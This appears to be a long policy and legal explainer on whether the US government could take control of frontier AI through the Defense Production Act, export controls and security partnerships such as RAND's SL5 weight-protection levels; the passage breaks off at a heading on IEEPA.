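# Would governments gain control of frontier AI anyway through emergency powers?

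## What is the argument that governments could take control of frontier AI anyway?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Private companies develop these models, and most of the leading developers are in the United States. Hostile states would like to steal the models, and security researchers doubt that a company can keep out the best foreign intelligence services without its own government's help. Critics fear that a government that helps guard a model may end up controlling it.

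One reply to the critics is that the state could take control anyway. The US president already has emergency powers, which let the executive act in war, crisis or a declared emergency without a new law. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can direct private industry for national defense. Export controls forbid sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or people without a license, and seizure powers let the government take possession of private property without the owner's consent. On this view, a developer that lets the government help gives up very little, because the government already has these powers.

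### Why stolen weights matter

A trained model is a large file of numbers learned in training, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024) studied what it would take to protect weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and the claim that companies cannot protect them from the strongest states by themselves comes from that report.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computing power to run the copy, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). He also needs the model's architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into, but he might be able to infer it from the weights. The copy then runs without the developer's restrictions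 or monitoring.

Distillation is different from stealing a model's file, though news coverage often conflates the two. A distiller imitates a stronger model by training a new one on its answers, without needing access to the file. Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defense agency CISA, warned in September 2026 of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation by China. RAND counts distillation as one of many routes of attack, but securing a data center does little to prevent it because the distiller is just asking the model questions.

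The public espionage cases so far mostly concern other kinds of secrets. Mint's *AI national security threat* recounts two. In January 2026, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and in October police arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. When CNBC asked about the recorder, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called state-sponsored espionage a reality for AI companies. He did not say that a state was behind the recorder, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

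### Can a company stop a state alone?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and described a security level for defending against each class. Security Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Level 5 (usually called SL5) is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

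The SL5 list calls for keeping the weights, outside production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. It also calls for supervising everyone who enters the facility, protecting the weights with eight independent layers of security, and matching the protection the US government requires for Top Secret material. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that implementing the full list would likely take help from the national security community. It suggested that developing and deploying the missing measures might take about five years.

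RAND's experts agreed on the two lowest security levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought Level 3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state. A company can manage without the government if the first group is right, and even government help may not add much security if the second is. The case for a partnership therefore depends on a middle position, that the strongest attackers can be stopped but only with resources a company lacks.

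Later work has kept to that middle position. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) turned from weights to the techniques and know-how behind them, which are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Their top level includes security-cleared staff, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. They write that some measures at the upper two levels "might not be achievable" without government involvement, a softer claim than the one from 2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn RAND's top level into a standard for AI data centers, still aiming for security that "could plausibly" defeat the best attackers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants,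 including decision-makers at AI labs, national security leaders and data-center operators, are working on a roadmap to the same level.

### What would a security partnership include?

A security partnership is an arrangement in which a government helps to protect a developer's models. The fullest plan comes from the first author of RAND's 2024 study: Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank IFP, argues that companies will underinvest if left to themselves, since they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and lose ground to rivals if they alone spend heavily on security. He wants the government to do several things:

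- develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, and speed up security clearances so that officials can share classified warnings with them;
- watch for foreign plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems, and pass the intelligence on;
- attack the companies' systems every quarter as an exercise, with teams from the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA using the methods of a hostile state;
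- build SL5 data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and run jointly with industry, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Those items differ considerably in what they give the government. An intelligence warning gives it nothing, while an exercise team learns where the weak points are. A government-owned data center puts the weights on government property, which raises the issue of custody, meaning physical or technical possession of the weights, the machines and the keys needed to run a model. Nevo also suggests that small pilot sites could serve as emergency shelters for models found after training to be critical to secure.

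Other proposals are lighter. IAPS's *After Mythos*, named after a powerful Anthropic model, proposes that the NSA offer voluntary threat detection to developers and to the data centers that hold frontier weights, along with a small pilot of secure facilities for running models. This arrangement could leave custody entirely with the companies.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is short.

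1. The state already holds strong legal powers over AI developers.
2. If the stakes were high enough, it would use them.
3. Therefore a security partnership changes little about how much control the state can have.

Officials have given the first two steps some support. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has claimed that the executive has a wide range of tools and would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". As for when the stakes would be high enough, The Cairo Review's 2026 article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* names four events that could push Washington toward deeper control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that regulators learn of too late, military dependence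 on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The article expects Washington to keep working indirectly for as long as it can, because an outright takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. A government might therefore be willing to use some of its powers but not others.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises are about what the law permits and what the government would choose to do, but the conclusion is about what the government could actually do. The argument needs a further premise, which its proponents tend to leave unstated, that legal power over a developer is much the same as actual control of its models.

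If an agency obtains a valid order for a company's model weights, the company may go to court, or it may hand over the file and leave the agency to find the machines, software and engineers to run it. If a partnership has already moved the weights into a government building where government staff hold the keys, the agency no longer needs an order to get possession, though it may still need permission to use them. A defender of the argument can answer that the two situations differ little, because companies rarely defy a valid order for long and the threat of one is usually enough.

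A government can also possess a model without any legal right to it. Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that China is stealing American weights and so has more extensive access to frontier models than the US government does. He offers no evidence of a theft. If he is right, China has more access even though it has no legal authority over the developers and the US government has plenty.

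### Control as a ladder

Government control of frontier AI can take many forms, from less to more intrusive, and need not happen in a single event. The Cairo Review argues that the word "nationalization" obscures more useful questions: who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has the final decision over its use. Owning a company is different from controlling these decisions. The US government has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but the stake alone does not settle who decides what Intel makes. Officials could also decide when an AI developer releases its models while the company stays in private hands.

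1. Being informed. The government learns what a developer is building and how its models perform. An executive order of 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Under an order of June 2026, The Cairo Review reports, developers can volunteer access to their models before release, through a 30-day process. The NSA has a key role in the voluntary testing program and wants access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

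2. Blocking release. The government keeps a model off the market or pulls it back. For 18 days in June 2026 two of the most capable American models went dark worldwide because of the US government, as Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts.

3. Priority access. The government gets to use a model before others, or when others cannot. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public and gave it to selected organizations; by early June 2026, reports had the NSA using it to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Anthropic had offered to work with the government, so the case illustrates priority access without showing that the government could have compelled it.

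4. Setting terms of use. The government decides what users may do with the model. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which supported lawful national-security work but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The quarrel was over whether a supplier may keep a veto of that kind.

5. Directing development. The government decides what the developer trains and where its computing capacity goes. An order to train a version of a model that accepts the two uses Anthropic refused would be an example. The Cairo Review places secret development programs and government-directed computing capacity at a later stage of US policy, one it treats as likely to come rather than already here.

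6. Possessing the weights. The government has custody and can run the model itself. IFP's proposed data centers would come close, and would reach this rung fully if officials also held the keys. A model that runs on a classified network is a less clear case, since the answer depends on who can copy the file, and on whether the developer or its cloud provider can still shut it off.

A government need not gain these levels of control in order. It could block a release while knowing little about the model, and in June 2026 one restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, over a reported way around its safeguards without giving the company evidence or specifics. It could also hold a copy of the weights without having a say in what the developer trains next. At each level, having the right to do something is different from being able to do it if the developer refuses. The "anyway"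 argument could hold for blocking a release but fail for directing research, so anyone who uses it has to say which level of control they mean.

### Which government?

The first premise is about lawful state action, which involves several actors, though the argument refers to "the state" as if it were one. The president or an agency invokes a power that Congress or the Constitution provides, the company can challenge the order in court, and Congress can change the statute.

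The argument might be sound for a lawful government but wrong for a faction within the executive that uses the machinery of government illegally. Such a faction might be a few officials in one agency, or it might include the president. It has no legal power that would support the first premise, so getting a frontier model would depend on whether it could reach the weights. A copy already in government custody could make that much easier.

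A defender can try to rescue the argument by appealing to force instead of law. People prepared to break the law could send armed men to a company's data center, with or without a partnership. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND also cautions that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and that companies will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. But this is a new argument with a new first premise, and it requires evidence about who would obey such orders and how quickly anyone could stop them, which the text of the Defense Production Act does not provide.

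Some conduct falls between the two because it may be lawful and still have few checks on it. The Cato Institute complains that the executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without much justification, since no specific statute or fixed rules constrain the executive. An official who used that latitude to punish a developer for its politics might not break the law, or might break it without anyone being able to prove it.

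## What can the Defense Production Act force an AI developer to do?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to help supply the Korean War. Three of the act's original seven parts, called titles, remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and direct where goods and services go. Title III lets the government offer companies money to expand production. Title VII contains the act's definitions and various other powers, including the power to demand information from businesses.

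In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the law the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. He thinks that whether the act can force Anthropic to comply depends almost entirely on what the government demands. He draws on Charlie Bullock's earlier analysis of how the act applies to AI and on a study of the act by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

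### Priorities and allocation

The central section of Title I, 50 U.S.C. 4511 (*Priority in contracts and orders*), gives the president a priorities power and an allocation power.

Under the priorities power, the President may require a company to perform contracts that he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other contracts. To ensure that priority, he may also require any person he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract. Under the allocation power, he may distribute materials, services and facilities in the manner and "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense.

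The president can use either power without declaring an emergency, but he must tie the order to national defense. Congress has widened that term over the years. It now covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A contract to supply AI to the military would easily meet this definition.

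Agencies use priority orders all the time, but Baker found that presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. The coronavirus pandemic was an exception, when both the Trump and Biden administrations used allocation to redirect medical supplies. Baker describes the power's broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Because allocation is so rarely used, courts have had few chances to decide how far it goes.

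Under subsection (b) of the same section, the president may use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that meeting defense needs in any other way would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. In March 2020, President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met this test.

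The Congressional Research Service presents these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the text of subsection (b) requires them only for orders that control general distribution in the civilian market. The president could therefore order one AI developer to serve the Pentagon first, or on different terms, without making either finding. An order about which members of the public may use a model would be more likely to require them, but the government could argue that subsection (b) covers only materials and that access to a model running on the developer's computers is a service.

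### How a rated order works

The government uses the priorities power by placing a rated order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other work. The president has delegated the power over industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department, which lets other agencies rate their own orders.

A rated order must include a rating, a signature, a statement that the order is for national defense, and a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" is not enough). The two ratings are DO, which goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX, which goes ahead of both DO and commercial orders. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. For some emergency orders the government can shorten the deadline to six hours.

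A company that accepts a rated order must reschedule its other work as far as the delivery date requires. It must also place rated orders with its own suppliers, so a developer that rents computers from a cloud company would pass the rating on to that company. The developer may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. The government may not use a rated order to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than necessary.

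The rules, at 15 C.F.R. 700.13, also let a company refuse a rated order in certain cases, provided it does not discriminate among customers. The grounds that matter most for an AI developer are:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

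All of these grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove them in a particular case. But it cannot give the president more power than Congress did, so a developer that had lost a ground for refusal under the rules could still argue in court that the statute does not authorize the order.

Willfully refusing without a valid ground is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The fine is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies*. Bullock expects a developer would comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary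 restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

### Money and information

Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Presidents use it often. On April 20, 2026, Trump issued five determinations making these incentives available to energy companies and waived the law's usual preconditions in each (Mondaq, *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*).

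Title III does not compel an AI developer to do anything, because the developer can turn the money down. A company that accepts may end up partly owned by the government. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and was set to become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite Title III as the authority for the purchase, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not explicitly authorize buying shares.

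Title VII is more coercive. It lets the president obtain information from any person as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. Willfully refusing carries the same maximum penalties as under Title I. If the company asks for confidentiality, the government may not publish the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense.

This is the only part of the DPA that a president has used to compel AI developers across the industry to act. President Biden relied on it for Executive Order 14110, which in 2023 required developers to share safety-test results and report on their training activities and model weights. Republicans criticized the requirement as overreach, and the order has since been rescinded.

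Rozenshtein thinks this history helps both sides. A developer would now struggle to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI. But a duty to report is a much lighter burden than a Title I order, and a demand is not lawful just because the act covers AI.

Title VII also allows voluntary agreements between the government and private firms. In 2026 Trump invoked this provision to address bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers could join a similar agreement on security, but the government could not use the provision to force them to join.

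### Moving the government to the front of the queue

If the Pentagon wanted to use a model that a developer already sells, it could demand that the developer answer its requests first when computing capacity is short. Rozenshtein treats the government's authority to demand this as well established, since agencies regularly use priority orders for defense purchases, including software and IT services. Other customers would have to wait, but the developer would keep the weights and its usual terms, and the government would get the same product as everyone else.

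The developer's strongest objection would be to an order for a model it does not sell. Suppose the Pentagon placed a rated order for access to a new model that the developer has finished but uses only internally. The developer could answer that it made the model for its own use and has filled no orders for it. The Commerce Department could direct it to accept the order anyway. They would then be disputing whether the president can make a company supply something it does not offer, which is also the main dispute when the government wants a model on new terms.

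### Supplying the model without usage restrictions

Anthropic's limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were in its contract with the Pentagon, so the government could demand the same model without those limits. Rozenshtein thought this was the most likely demand.

The government would say that only the terms of sale change, while the model's weights and capabilities stay the same. It could place a rated order, but Anthropic could then object that the buyer refuses its regularly established terms, and the Commerce Department would have to override that objection. The government could instead use the allocation power and rely on the phrase "upon such conditions".

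Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that because it offers no customer a Claude without them, the government is asking for a new product. Whether this argument succeeds depends on whether the DPA lets the president compel a company to supply things it does not ordinarily make. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it does. Baker thinks the text does not go that far, and that if Congress meant to require this, the requirement "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

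The wording gives Baker some support. The power to require acceptance of a contract appears in the same clause as the priorities power, and its stated purpose is "assuring such priority". One can read that as a way to stop companies from avoiding priority orders by refusing them, and not as a general power to assign companies new work. But the president may impose such contracts on anyone he finds "capable of their performance", and a company can be capable of making something it has never sold.

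A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's answer is that the DPA is explicitly a law for directing the economy, so Congress did authorize some compulsion. Rozenshtein accepts this, but he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

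Bullock judged that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government. The Commerce Department's own allocation rules, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, weigh against the government. The department may issue allocation orders only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply, or when relying on them would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. It must first write a plan describing the supply problem, and a dispute with one company over contract terms is not a shortage. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers.

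The rules also forbid a company under an allocation order from imposing terms that differ from its earlier ones. This protects the government by stopping suppliers from exploiting the order, but it also makes the supplier's earlier terms the starting point, and Anthropic's included the restrictions. The government could reply that a limit on what sellers may add does not limit the conditions a president may set, and the department could rewrite its rules. Until it does, the developer has a better case than it would under the statute alone.

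### Retraining the model without its safeguards

Some limits on a model come from its training rather than the contract. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a government might order a developer to retrain a model to remove those refusals.

A demand to retrain a model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that retraining is a service under the act, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that a court would readily accept this argument, given the major questions doctrine.

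He compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, concluding that it wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would start from a stronger position under the DPA, which itself authorizes the government to compel production, than the FBI did under the All Writs Act, a procedural law that only fills gaps in the courts' powers. Courts might still refuse to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

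Forced retraining also raises a First Amendment question. If a developer's decisions about training are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to remove safeguards on weapons and surveillance would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression. Several justices were skeptical about how far that protection extends, and legal writers disagree about whether it covers training AI models, so a developer could make this argument in court but could not count on winning.

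The government might avoid some of these problems if the developer had kept a version of the model from before it trained in the safeguards. The government could then claim to be asking for something that already exists. The developer would answer that it keeps that version for its own use and has never sold it.

A retraining order would also need people to carry it out. The priorities power excludes contracts of employment, so the president could not use it to make an engineer stay at the company and do the work. If its staff resigned over the order, a developer could fail to comply without intending to.

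This uncertainty does not necessarily help the developer. Baker observes that a power the government might have can give it enough leverage to get its way in consultations. Rozenshtein makes the same point about Hegseth, who did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Someone who argues that governments would gain control anyway can fairly count this as a form of control. But it depends on the company being willing to give in, and a company prepared to sue has good arguments against everything beyond priority access.

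### Could an order reach the weights?

Each of these demands would leave the weights with the developer. An agency that wanted its own copy would have to demand it under one of the act's powers, and none of them fits well.

The government could place a rated order for a model's weights. A developer that sells only access to its models has never supplied the weights to a customer, so it could refuse on the ground that it does not supply the item or makes it only for its own use. But if the developer has sold copies, for example to a cloud provider, the own-use rule obliges it to accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in the past two years. A developer that supplied its weights to a government site under contract, as part of a security partnership, might also find it harder to refuse an order for the next model's weights, because it could no longer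 say that it never supplies them.

The government could try to use the allocation power to make an AI developer hand over a file. The Commerce Department can issue an order called a directive, which requires a company to take or refrain from taking certain actions, and a government lawyer could argue that these include handing over a file. But the examples in the eCFR all concern how a company uses what it has: stopping or reducing production, not using certain materials, or diverting facilities from one purpose to another.

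Those examples fit computing capacity much better than they fit weights. A directive could reassign part of a data center from a commercial training run to defense work, and a set-aside, another type of order, could require the company to reserve capacity for rated orders. If a real shortage of computing power justified it, allocation might therefore give the government some say over what a developer builds, while the company kept the weights.

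The act also lets the president collect information, but only what he needs to administer or enforce it. Knowing which models a company has could help him do that. Weights are literally information too, so the government could try to use this power to get them. But it would be a stretch to call a demand for a working copy of a model an inquiry, since the government would be getting the product itself. Biden's 2023 order called for reports about weights, not the weights themselves.

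Title II of the original DPA let the president requisition property, a power that would have suited a government seeking control of frontier AI. Congress let it expire in 1953, when it renewed only Titles I, III and VII, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. That is consistent with the U.S. Code, which lists the June 30, 1953 act the group cites among the DPA's amendments, and with the Congressional Research Service, which says only those three titles remain.

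The lapse of Title II also weakens the argument that Title I lets the government force a handover. Congress originally put the power to take property in its own title, which suggests it did not think the power to place and prioritize orders already covered taking property. The government could answer that buying a copy under a compulsory contract is a sale rather than a taking, since the company would be paid and would keep its own copy. That answer has some force, but it depends on the disputed claim that the government can compel a company to sell something it does not sell.

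### When the act expires

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. When a renewal is late, the temporary powers lapse, as they did from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

Since then Congress has extended the act for short periods. One extension ran to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense policy law, passed in December 2025, extended the act to September 30. Congress then included another extension in a stopgap funding bill. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026. The House approved the Senate-passed bill, including the DPA extension, by 370 votes to 48, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

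The stopgap was in force on October 29, 2026, and Congress had not decided what would follow it. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists the likely outcomes as a large year-end package, another short extension into early 2027, or a mix of both. The annual defense bill, which included the DPA extension in December 2025, had passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

Unless Congress renews the act by December 11, the president will lose the priorities and allocation powers that an order to an AI developer would depend on. A few provisions would survive, including the one for voluntary agreements. A permanent lapse seems unlikely because Congress has renewed the act so often. But the claim that the state "already" holds these powers depends on Congress continuing to renew them, and Congress let them lapse for several weeks in 2025.

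### What the reform bill would change

H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would renew the act for longer, until September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 and reported it on April 15, 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

The bill would delete the words "or appropriate" from the main clause of Title I, so the president would have to deem an order necessary to national defense. The wording would be stricter, but he would still decide whether an order met it. The bill would also raise the maximum fine under Title I from $10,000 to $100,000.

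The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency for some uses of Title I, and limit those uses to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. Both limits are in subsection (b), which concerns control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so a president who wanted one developer to supply the Pentagon would still not need to declare an emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency condition more broadly, as applying whenever the president invokes Title I.

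Another clause in the bill would let agencies that hold Title I powers waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. Regulations contain a developer's clearest grounds for refusing a rated order, as well as the limits on when the Commerce Department may use allocation. If frontier models count as critical technologies, an agency could try to set those protections aside, and the developer would have to rely on the statute and the Constitution.

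## How much control do export controls and economic emergency powers give?

The Defense Production Act lets the government demand goods and services from a company. Export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 mostly let it forbid a company from dealing with foreigners. This is a significant power over an American frontier developer, because it sells all over the world, employs researchers from abroad and may run its models on computers in other countries. In June 2026, one letter under export control law led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, including Americans.

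### How export controls work

The main export control statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Before 2018, the export regulations were based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a declared emergency, but the 2018 act does not require one.

The U.S. Code (2021) defines an export to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An item can be a physical good, software or technology, and technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The controls also apply to transfers within a company, so a developer that copies a controlled file to its own office in London has exported it.

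The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, each under a classification number, and another list of foreign persons and uses that it considers a threat. An exporter checks the item, the destination, the recipient and the use, and applies for a license if the regulations require one. The bureau can refuse the license, attach conditions to it, or suspend or revoke it later.

It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. This "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a general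 rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Congress told the executive to use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. A developer would have trouble enforcing those limits, because section 4821 of Title 50 exempts decisions under the act from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually rely on to challenge an agency. The developer could still sue, arguing that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. But willfully violating the controls carries up to 20 years in prison and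 a $1 million fine, far more than under the Defense Production Act, so few executives would ignore a letter while they waited for a ruling.

### Foreign staff

A French researcher who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa is a foreign person under the act. If her employer shares controlled technology with her, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to France, and the employer needs whatever license it would need to send the technology there. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

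In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that model weights fit export control law better than anything else a developer has, because they are the technology itself. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a control on the weights alone would mostly affect the developer's own foreign employees. He warns that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government, and would make it very hard to recruit foreign talent in the long run.

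A developer could argue that model weights are object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes from the deemed-export rule. Weights are billions of numbers that only a machine can use, so they look at least as much like object code as like a blueprint. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic letter, concludes that giving someone the weights probably does release technology, because the weights and the architecture together are the entire working model.

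### Foreign customers

It is much less clear that a developer exports anything when a foreigner merely uses its model, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the customer receives only its answers.

Harvard Law Review notes that in 2016 the bureau said "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The government would likely reply that a foreign lab with access to a model can distill it, so access may be nearly as good as having the technology. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backward from it to source code.

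The government could instead treat some of the model's answers as exports. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable where an answer contains information someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The theory would not cover harmless answers such as a translated email, so to cut off foreigners altogether, the government would have to show that the developer's safeguards cannot reliably block the dangerous ones. The letter to Anthropic did not use this theory, since it named the models themselves and did not identify which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

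So the government has a good claim to control weights but a doubtful claim to control ordinary use. Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23. About a week later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, although the letter did not forbid Americans to use them. Its business customers had a similar difficulty, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), because their internal software might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to the model. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. The 2018 act lets the president control what Americans do, as distinct from the items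 they transfer, only for a short list of subjects such as missiles, chemical weapons and foreign intelligence services. It mostly does not cover a model that Americans train, run and use entirely within the United States.

### The 2025 rule on weights, and the rules now

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The entry covered closed models, whose weights are unpublished, if training took at least 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not believe any existing model met the test but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The entry excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. It also covered weights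 trained abroad on certain American chips.

Exporters would have needed a license for every destination. The bureau would have presumed approval for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and denial for most other places, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). This would have given the government a large say in where developers could keep their best models, but not a copy of the models.

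Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the bureau told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A new rule, effective November 19, 2026, formally repealed it and removed the entry on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government could still try to control a model's weights with an "is informed" letter.

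The November rule is mainly about chips, and its chief target is Chinese companies that rent American computing power in third countries. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low, at less than half the amount the 2025 rule let companies export without a license as a small order. The rule makes no exception for data centers that American companies operate abroad.

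The rule could therefore affect an American developer with no Chinese operations. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it extends to data-center customers that provide models to companies in the restricted countries. If a developer rents machines in Malaysia and sells access to its models there to a Chinese-owned firm, the data center may need a license to continue.

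The legal basis for all this is uncertain. The bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that the bureau clearly has authority over remote use without it. If a court held that renting out a computer is not an export, the argument that using a model is an export would also look weaker.

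### What IEEPA adds

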